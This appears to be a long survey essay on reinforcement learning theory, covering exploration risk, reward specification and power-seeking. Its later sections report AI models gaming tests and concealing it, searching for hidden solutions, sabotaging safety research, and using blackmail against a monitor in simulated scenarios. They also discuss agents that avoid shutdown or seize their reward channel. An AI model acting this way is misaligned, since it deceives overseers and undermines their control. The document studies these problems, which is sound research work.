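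A robot that recognised each building and stored two estimates could stop learning, so such examples depend on the agent being small. A bigger computer might remove the need to keep learning. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this dependence on size by putting the agent inside its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any program, including an agent, and because the agent occupies a finite patch of cells, the rest of the grid is always larger.

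They prove that an agent's capacity limits its "interactivity", a measure that is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. An agent that tries to maximise interactivity must never stop learning. This supports Sutton's conclusion only for that goal, which was designed to reward continual adaptation. An agent rewarded for collecting cans in one unchanging hall can still learn the best policy and stop learning, however big the rest of the universe is.

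The big world hypothesis is therefore right that no real agent can be optimal across everything it might meet, but an agent can be optimal at small tasks. Any agent's hardware also has a best program, and for many large tasks that program probably keeps learning.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis with Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that a single underlying function produces reality and that large models will approximate it more and more accurately. An agent trained inside a good enough model could then work in the real world without further learning.

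### AIXI as the end of a continuum

Genewein and colleagues also expect larger systems to get closer to an ideal. They use the Legg–Hutter score to place machines on a continuum. AGI, which they define as roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, comes first. Superintelligence, which outperforms large groups of experts on almost everything, is further along. AIXI is at the end, which real systems can approach but never reach.

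They use this picture to give a partial theoretical defence of how developers build language models. Pretraining lowers the sum of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. This sum is also the number of bits needed to compress the text using the model's predictions. AIXI's prior also favours short descriptions. One can therefore see pretraining as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor, to which developers would add planning and decision-making. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and list continual learning among the weaknesses of current models.

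Treating AIXI as an ideal doesn't directly contradict the big world hypothesis. Proponents of both views agree that nobody can build AIXI and that every real agent approximates. AIXI also never stops learning, since it updates its beliefs after every step. The disagreement is over how much people building limited agents can learn from an unlimited ideal. AIXI never has to choose what to remember, which Sutton considers a large part of the problem.

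The mathematics supports a continuum only in a weak sense. Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, but the policy in their proof is a table of AIXI's first moves. With γ = 0.9 and ten possible responses at each step, a table that came within 0.001 would need about 10⁶⁵ entries, and filling it in would require knowing AIXI's moves. Leike showed that a program allowed to revise its answers any number of times before they settle can find a nearly optimal policy, but no such program can compute AIXI's policy itself. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains.

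The end of the continuum also depends on the choice of language. Genewein and colleagues write that this choice is often considered irrelevant in the limit but may matter in practice. It is irrelevant in the limit for prediction, but the dogmatic prior shows that it can matter forever for agents. The score therefore ranks agents objectively only for people who already agree on a prior. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and their rough ordering of AGI and superintelligence doesn't need it to be exact.

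More computing power may not bring an agent closer to optimal if its problems also grow. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision-maker with limited memory who must work out which of many possible states the world is in. If memory grows faster than the number of states, the decision-maker's losses fall to zero. If the number of states grows at least as fast as memory, the decision-maker eventually ignores almost all of them. Performance then eventually gets worse, despite the added memory, when no small group of states is especially likely.

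The Legg–Hutter score assumes a fixed set of environments, with most of the weight on simple ones, so extra computing power can always help. A world full of other agents that are also getting more capable may be closer to the second case.

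## The cost and danger of exploration

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action it estimates to be worse to find out whether it is. If the agent can undo its mistakes, it loses only some reward by exploring, but if it can't, it can lose all its future reward in a single trial.

### The price of finding out

The simplest example is the two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly pulls one of two arms, and each pull either succeeds or fails. Suppose arm A succeeds 60% of the time and arm B 50% of the time, but the agent doesn't know these rates.

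An agent that always pulls the arm with the better record can get stuck on the worse arm. If it tries each arm once, there is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A fails and B succeeds. A's record is then 0% and B's will always stay above that, so the agent pulls B forever. Over 10,000 pulls, it gets about 1,000 fewer successes than it would by always pulling A. Given the 20% chance of this happening, the expected loss is about 200 successes. To escape, the agent would have to pull A even though A has the worse record.

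In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how little exploration a consistently good learner can get away with. A learner is consistently good if its regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of pulls, whatever the two success rates are. Over n pulls, such a learner must try the worse arm about

ln n / KL times, where KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average pull of B gives that B's success rate is 0.5 rather than 0.6. For 10,000 pulls, ln n is 9.21, so the learner must try B about 450 times. Each try loses 0.1 successes on average, for a total loss of about 45. Over a million pulls, the number of tries rises only to about 680.

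The bound is asymptotic, so it describes how exploration grows as n becomes very large and may not hold for a particular n. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.59, the formula gives about 44,000 tries in 10,000 pulls, which is impossible. Leike cites a worst-case result for a fixed number of pulls. With k arms and m pulls, any learner loses at least a constant times √(km) on some set of success rates.

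### Two doors

These results assume that after a bad pull the agent can pull again. Leike describes a case from Hutter's work in which it can't try again. An agent faces two doors and can never come back through the one it chooses. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to a reward of 0 at every step forever. In the other world, the rewards are swapped.

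An agent that goes left has no regret in the first world, but a regret of m after m steps in the second. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is m/2 in both. No learner can do well in every such world, because the agent gets no information until it can no longer use it.

Prior beliefs help only if they are right. The robot with the dogmatic prior stayed in the hall to avoid a bad door that did not exist. Optimality in the limit doesn't help either, because a trapped agent still counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter think this flaw is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with traps.

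Most theory rules out such traps by assumption. Leike's regret result for Thompson sampling, for example, requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Formally, if an agent behaves badly until step t and then switches to the best policy, the value it has lost by then must approach zero as t grows. This is still a strong requirement with a constant discount rate, because a trap that takes 20 steps to leave does as much harm at step one million as at step one. The environment would therefore have to make recovery faster and faster.

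### A theorem about curiosity

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that exploring enough to be optimal in the limit is dangerous. Their theorem applies to any event, including the agent's destruction. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable situation in which a fixed routine would cause the event with at least some probability ε.

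The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly optimal in the limit in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. It also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment keeps reward close to the maximum forever. With probability 1, the event then either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They compare it to a mental hospital, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction, so removing every such means would also leave the patient unable to do much else.

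The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the agent has tried some routine n times and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but pays the maximum reward for ever after one more try.
2. An agent that is optimal in the limit must do well in that environment too, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every later try, so the agent repeats every routine infinitely often.
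3. If a routine destroys the agent with probability ε each time, the agent survives N tries with probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which approaches zero. With ε = 1%, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because they may keep facing chances of destruction as long as those chances become rare enough. Thompson sampling and BayesExp, the two exploring agents from the previous section, try everything in this way, even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption.

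One objection is that the theorem sets an unreasonable standard. One of its authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and sensibly never tested it. An agent that is optimal in the limit would have to test it repeatedly, while AIXI would not, because it eventually stops exploring.

Cohen and colleagues explain the reason with a simpler Bayesian agent. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 at first but may switch to giving 1 at some unknown time, and the agent assigns a 50% chance to this never happening. With γ = 0.9, one try at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent should explore. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, less than the safe 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. They call this behaviour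 reasonable. The theorem is therefore a better argument against pursuing optimality in the limit than against exploration in general.

The theorem also gives no time limit, so an agent that explores rarely enough might work safely for longer than anyone needs it. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge for chess programs, which can't destroy themselves but play well. Finally, the No Heaven assumption fails for some ordinary tasks. A heating controller that earns full reward whenever the room is at the right temperature might earn it forever.

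### Safer ways to learn

Several methods replace dangerous trials with knowledge from other sources. In a simulator, an agent can crash repeatedly without damaging anything. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that practice with feedback from a learned world model raised a real robot's average success on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. On the hardest task, success rose from 23.3% to only 48.9%. Simulators are least reliable at modeling physical contact, which is crucial when a robot has to fit one part into another.

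An agent can also learn from records of what others did. This adds no danger during training, but the records don't show what would have happened if those others had acted differently. Developers therefore often penalise the agent for behaviour that the records don't cover, which means giving up any better policy that depends on such behaviour.

A third option is to defer to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, never explores by itself, but hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. But it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, since it may never learn about things the mentor doesn't try, and it is only as safe as its mentor.

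*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. This is the product of the chances for each round, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Low average regret is therefore not enough. Total regret must approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either constantly ask a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help can approach zero.

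Other methods put a limit on risk. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOOPER, which needs a cautious fallback policy from a simulator or records. Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm so far, such as damage from collisions, to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking the action and then switching to the fallback. If the total reaches the limit, the fallback takes over.

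For example, suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4, and the agent predicts a further cost of 3. If it adds a penalty of 4 because it is unsure of the prediction, the total is 11 and it is not allowed to try the action. Once more data has reduced the penalty to 2, the total is 9 and the agent is allowed to try it.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within its cost limit throughout. Their proof of safety assumes that the fallback is safe, that the car's behaviour doesn't change too abruptly, and that the agent estimates its uncertainty correctly. The proof limits only the expected cost, so a single accident remains possible. SOOPER also can't solve the two-door problem, where no fallback is safe in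 both worlds. Learning over a single lifetime, without resets, is still an open problem for this approach.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require a plan to be safe in each of several sampled models of how the world might work. Checking these samples is easier than computing the true worst case, but it can miss a danger that appears in none of them.

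Pretraining lets a robot begin with sensible actions and explore only close to them. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to adjust the movements that a large pretrained model proposed, and penalized large adjustments. Removing this penalty hurt performance more than removing any other part they tested.

An agent that stays close to a pretrained model may miss a very different and better solution, but it can still discover new behavior. When plugging in a network cable, the robot learned to press and wiggle the connector, which no human demonstration had shown. Half of its attempts at this step were faster than every demonstration.

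### Practice in a chemistry laboratory

In *VLA-Precision*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined pretraining with human help on nine chemistry tasks performed by real robot arms. They started with π0.5, a large model pretrained to control robots, and trained it on 60 to 120 demonstrations of each task. The robot then practised by reinforcement learning while a person stood by to take over when necessary. For comparison, they trained another copy of π0.5 on 120 to 200 demonstrations per task, without practice.

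| Task | Allowed position error | Success from demonstrations only | Success after practice | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a rack of tubes | 0.25 mm | 85% | 100% | 27 min |
| Attaching a pipette tip | 0.25 mm | 50% | 100% | 44 min |
| Moving glass cuvettes | 0.3 mm | 40% | 90% | 65 min |
| Brushing a test tube with two arms | 3.25 mm | 10% | 95% | 87 min |
| Average of all nine tasks | | 67.8% | 98.3% | 45.8 min |

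After practice, the robots failed in 3 of 180 test trials. Each task had only 20 trials, though, so a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%. On the five tasks for which Su and colleagues report human help in detail, people corrected about 2,500 small movements per task, or just under three minutes of human control at 15 movements a second.

Most of the robots' ability came from earlier training. According to Xu and colleagues, models of this kind learn from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations before they are applied to a new task. HIL-SERL, an earlier method that trains a small network without such a model, succeeded in only 2.8% of trials on the chemistry tasks, though it had come close to perfect on shorter and less varied tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. These experiments are strong evidence that experience can perfect a skill quickly,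 but they provide little evidence about learning one from scratch.

Training a robot can take longer than the amount of data it collects suggests. Xu and colleagues' method raised success at driving in a screw from 20% to 65%, but it needed 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. On the cable task, collecting the first five minutes of data took about 40 minutes, including resets and other delays.

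### When each result takes years

A chemistry robot takes about 28 seconds per attempt, so it could make 1,000 attempts in under eight hours. In medicine, the result of one attempt may take years. Suppose two treatments cure 60% and 50% of patients, like the two arms of the bandit, but doctors can't tell who is cured until a year later. If they waited for each result before treating the next patient, 10,000 patients would take 10,000 years.

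Treating 1,000 patients a year would reduce this to ten years, but in the first year the learner has no results to go on. If it divides the patients equally, it loses about 50 cures that year, more than the roughly 45 that the Lai–Robbins formula gives for all 10,000 patients. A smaller first group would lose fewer cures but give weaker evidence about how to treat the next group.

Faster computers don't make real-world trials finish sooner. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. An agent could use the extra computing power to choose better experiments and learn more from each one. But if a question needs four five-year trials, each designed from the results of the last, the answer still takes 20 years. Some people regard this delay as a safety brake.

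When a final result takes a long time to arrive, researchers can sometimes measure something sooner. Engineers heat a material to make it age faster, and doctors may check whether a tumour has shrunk instead of waiting to see how long the patient lives. Both methods depend on a model of how the early measurement relates to the final result, and the model can be wrong. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and found that two of them increased deaths.

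## Where the reward comes from and how it goes wrong

Planning, optimality and exploration all assume that the agent already has a reward. If that reward is a poor measure of what people want, an agent that learns to get more of it may serve them worse.

### What a single number can express

The reward hypothesis holds that a single number can express any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

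- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B still does so after mixing both with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

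The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic axioms of rational choice, which guarantee that each history has a numerical utility u. The fifth lets that utility break up into one reward per step:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the ordinary return, except that the discount may differ from step to step.

Some reasonable goals break these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis excludes goals whose parts people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. Justice and mercy may be two such parts.

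Hard limits can break independence. Suppose the can-collecting robot must collect as many cans as possible while breaking at most 0.5 plates per round on average. Plan A collects 4 cans and breaks nothing. Plan B collects 10 cans but always breaks a plate, which exceeds the limit, so plan A is better. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each round and does nothing on tails. Plan A then averages 2 cans, while plan B averages 5 cans and 0.5 broken plates, which is within the limit. The coin affects both plans in the same way but makes plan B better, so no fixed reward for cans and plates gives both rankings.

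Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied rewards that depend only on the agent's current situation and action. They proved that such a reward cannot express some very simple tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" for an agent that observes only its position. Another of their tasks is like alternating between two rooms and pressing a different button in each. If V(red, blue) is the value of pressing red in the first room and blue in the second, then

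V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

because each side counts every button in every room once. The two correct policies therefore cannot both be worth more than the two wrong ones. The problem disappears if the agent remembers which button it pressed last, because the designer can then reward a change of colour. Bowling and colleagues show that the original task breaks their fifth condition, and that extra memory also rescues some goals that penalise risk.

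Abel and colleagues also found that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This is a problem for a general agent, because its designer cannot know in advance every environment it will work in. Still, most ordinary goals probably come close enough to meeting the five conditions. The larger practical problem is measuring the reward, since the theorem guarantees only that a suitable one exists.

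### Ratings, checkers and measurements

Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent that helps someone learn Spanish. Its designer could get a reward from several sources.

| Source | Reward for the tutor | Typical wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | A teacher reads a lesson and scores it | Minutes | The teacher judges the lesson before anyone has learned from it |
| AI rating | A language model scores the lesson against a list of criteria | Seconds | The model makes mistakes, and the list leaves things out |
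| Automatic checker | A program compares the lesson's verb tables with a correct set | Under a second | It covers only what has a known right answer |
| Measurement of the world | The learner takes an exam | Months | Other things affect the score, and the score is not the skill |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explains that mathematics and code suit reinforcement learning because checking a final answer or running a set of tests can settle whether an attempt succeeded. The check is fast and takes little computation, and a failed attempt harms nobody, so a model can practise millions of times. Some checks are more reliable than others. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests don't cover.

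Most work has no such check. Medical advice has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe, and two good doctors may word it very differently. The results of a business decision may take years to appear, and by then many other things will have affected them.

### Training without a clear check

Developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer to a particular question. A language model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the points for those criteria divided by the total available. A rubric for advice on a fever might give 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for the correct dose of medicine and 2 for mentioning fluids. An answer that meets only the first two criteria gets a reward of 0.8. Adding a false statement doesn't lower the reward unless a criterion covers it.

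Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which a mixture of checker and rubric rewards did better than either alone.

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested how reliable rubrics remain during training. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using either a weak or a strong language model as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judge's decisions but did not influence training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how often all three panel models rejected credit that the model had just begun to get for a criterion.

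| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| New credit the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

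With the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to give answers that the judge would wrongly accept, such as ones that met only half of a two-part criterion. Its reward kept rising after its real performance had stopped improving. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, it lost a quarter of its earlier gain by the end of training.

Training with a better judge did not solve the whole problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for penalties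 for errors or unwanted content.

The panel consisted of AI models, and the researchers ran each main condition only once. Still, the large gap between the two comparisons shows that a judge can apply a rubric correctly and reward a worse answer. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to far more kinds of work, but that work is still harder to check than mathematics.

### A tutor rewarded by exam results

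Silver and Sutton's language tutor gets its reward from an exam instead of a judge, so the reward measures something that really happened to the learner. But the tutor could drill the learner on past papers instead of teaching the language.

| Strategy | Exam score | Actual skill |
|---|---|---|
| Teach Spanish | 80 | 80 |
| Drill past papers | 95 | 50 |

A tutoring agent that maximises the exam score will drill the learner, gaining 15 points of reward while the learner loses 30 points of skill. Better exploration makes this more likely, because an agent that never tried drilling would have kept teaching.

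The exam may have been a good measure before the agent began optimizing for it, since among learners who study in the usual way, those with higher scores probably do speak better Spanish. The score becomes unreliable when an agent searches for whatever raises it, including methods that few human teachers would use. Reward hacking means getting a high measured reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. A reward grounded in the world, as Silver and Sutton want, can therefore still be the wrong reward.

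To correct such faults, Silver and Sutton rely on their adjustable reward, which combines measured signals according to the user's feedback. They call this bi-level optimisation because an outer learning process adjusts the reward that an inner one maximises. They hope a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of learning, and they compare the process to how people set goals for one another and change them when somebody exploits them.

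For example, the learner visits Madrid, cannot order a meal and complains. The reward function then adds a second signal, the learner's score in a recorded conversation:

reward = w × exam score + (1 − w) × conversation score

If teaching produces a conversation score of 75 and drilling produces 45, the tutor will teach whenever w is below 2/3. With equal weights, teaching earns 77.5 and drilling earns 70, so one complaint was enough to fix the problem.

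But the tutor could find a third strategy, which is to drill past papers and also have the learner memorise answers for the conversation.

| Strategy | Exam | Conversation | Reward with equal weights | Actual skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach Spanish | 80 | 75 | 77.5 | 80 |
| Drill past papers | 95 | 45 | 70 | 50 |
| Drill and memorise answers | 95 | 85 | 90 | 55 |

This strategy scores higher than teaching on both measures, so no choice of w will make the tutor teach. The user has to notice the problem again and find a new signal.

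### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, argues that every possible combination of signals could have this defect. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he imagines a reward function that can weight 100 signals in any way. If a sufficiently capable agent would behave dangerously under every weighting, no method of choosing the weights would make it safe. For example, an agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a machine, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

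An agent can also game user feedback, for instance by pressuring the user to sound happy. Byrnes accepts that developers can usually correct a bad reward after seeing its effects, and he expects this to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and work around it, which raises a separate problem, interference with the reward channel.

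He adds that a good reward might not be enough. The agent chooses plans using its learned estimates of value, and these can be wrong in situations it has never met. The real reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan.

The best reply is that developers could delay the reward until the user is sure of the result. The tutor would be rewarded only after the learner had lived in Spanish for six months, not for the exam. Byrnes suggests a version of this in the discussion under his post, and agrees that it could produce useful and profitable agents until they could seize control of the reward. The agents would have to learn from rare, late rewards, which he expects developers to achieve anyway. A commenter also argues that reward hacking makes agents less useful, so companies will have to solve much of the problem before they can build very capable ones.

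The disagreement then depends largely on whether people can recognise a bad result after the fact. They can usually tell whether a learner speaks Spanish or whether money has arrived in a bank account. Byrnes's counterexample is AI safety research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound. An agent rewarded for convincing them might learn to do so whether or not its arguments are correct.

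Silver and Sutton's remedy is a sensible way to correct mistakes that users notice in time and can undo, and they acknowledge that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes is right that they do not explain how to deal with other mistakes. His stronger claim, that every weighting would be dangerous, relies on examples and assumes an agent that can outplan its users. He also thinks a safe reward function probably exists.

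In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes also argues that gaming will get worse because designers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. Rubrics weaken this argument, since a language model can now apply criteria written in plain English. But Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that these rewards can go wrong too.

### Reward hacking in current models

Some reward hacking is harmless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to score answers, which happened to give higher scores to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models, which mentioned them excessively.

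Cheating on software tasks is more serious. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited faults in the tests, found hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. A model's time horizon is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Reward hacking can therefore make a system's capability hard to measure, as well as making the system less useful.

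In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models would look for an answer that was not there. Nine models got three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including Linux. Gui removed the official solutions from the test environment and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still searched for an existing solution instead of working one out, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. More models did so on the harder tasks.

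Gui did not count routine browsing of a project's history or remembering a solution from training as cheating, so the results suggest that the models searched deliberately. The results do not show how often models cheat in ordinary work, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating. Gui's explanation is that the models learned to cheat in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without such leaks.

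*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, describes a tendency to cheat in early experiments. The developers added training data about proper behaviour and built a separate agent to search each training environment for ways to cheat. They fixed what it found and repeated the search until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. This should remove many bad rewards, although a stronger model might find a loophole that the agent missed. The method also relies on preparing environments in advance, which nobody can do for an agent that learns continually from the open world.

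Asking a model not to cheat may not stop it from cheating. In one test that MIRI cites, the rate of reward hacking rose from 80% with the original instructions to 95% with instructions to use only the methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Newer tests make cheating easier to measure by planting shortcuts, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants them in 89 coding environments and provides records of 2,225 attempts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants them in machine-learning research tasks, where seven leading agents try to raise a score.

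### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments with loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the study and partly replicates it.

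The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was to tell the model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on the tasks, but the cheating no longer spread to other behaviour. A likely explanation is that learning to do something the model associates with bad conduct makes it more likely to behave badly in general, and permission weakens that association.

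Jose and Stastny tested this on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then scored other misbehaviour from 0 to 1 by averaging eight ratings from simulated conversations in two scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague.

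Across five training runs, models that cheated without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than the scores of models that never learned to cheat. Models that had permission scored about the same as those that never cheated. Because the researchers set up the tasks to produce cheating, the result shows what cheating can lead to, but not how often it happens in normal training. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested, so developers cannot assume that the remedy always works.

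Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model a lasting version of this permission before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

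## What autonomous pursuit of optimal solutions would involve

A model that cheats on a coding test usually does little damage, because people chose its task and tools and decided when it would stop. An agent that works alone for months makes more of these choices itself. Its autonomy depends on how much people let it decide: the individual steps, the sub-goals, how to use time and resources, or the goal itself.

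| System | Steps | Sub-goals | Time and resources | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Chooses its moves | Has none beyond comparing positions | Divides up a fixed clock on fixed hardware | The rules fix it |
| Coding agent repairing a program | Chooses its edits and commands | Chooses most of them | Works within a budget and permissions | The user sets it in each request |
| Agent told to cut a factory's energy use by a tenth in a year | Chooses them | Chooses them | Decides how to spend an annual budget | People set it once, and the agent has to interpret it |

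Autonomy is separate from skill. A chess engine comes closer to optimal decisions than any coding agent does, but it can choose only chess moves. None of these systems picks its own final goal, and even OaK, Sutton's design for an agent that invents its own sub-tasks, gets its reward from outside. The factory agent comes nearest to picking its own goal, because its instructions leave gaps. For example, moving production to another site would cut the factory's energy use, and the agent has to work out whether that counts as meeting its goal.

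Long tasks are also hard to supervise. An agent that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 in a year. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take 4,380 hours, which is more than two people working full time for a year. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that, by default, people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals, and that systems may be harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking.

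### Why optimal policies keep options open

Almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can do little towards the goal once it is off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a formal version of this argument for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

Suppose the can-collecting robot can either shut down or enter a corridor, from which it can settle permanently in the hall, the kitchen or the storeroom. Each of these four end states gives a fixed reward at every step. If the four rewards are drawn at random from the same range, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A patient robot shuts down only if shutdown has the highest reward, so it avoids shutdown under three in four reward functions.

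The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the rewards are 9, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the end states, and 18 of these put the 9 somewhere other than shutdown. The theorem generalises this count. For any reward function, at least half of the versions made by shuffling its rewards among the states favour the action that keeps more options open. It holds under these conditions:

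- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent follows an optimal policy.
- The reward depends only on the state the agent is in.
- The options that follow one action include a matching copy of everything that follows the other. In the example, any one of the three rooms matches shutdown.
- For results about end states, the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

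The last condition affects the size of the tendency. If the corridor also has a random reward, and all rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions that favour the corridor is

1/2 + γ/4

This is 50% for an agent that maximizes only the next reward and 72.5% when γ is 0.9. It approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

One objection is that developers don't draw rewards at random. If a quarter of reward functions favour shutting down, a developer can pick one of those. The proportion also depends on how one describes the world. If the robot could shut down in any of three rooms, and the model treated these as separate states, half of the reward functions would favour shutting down.

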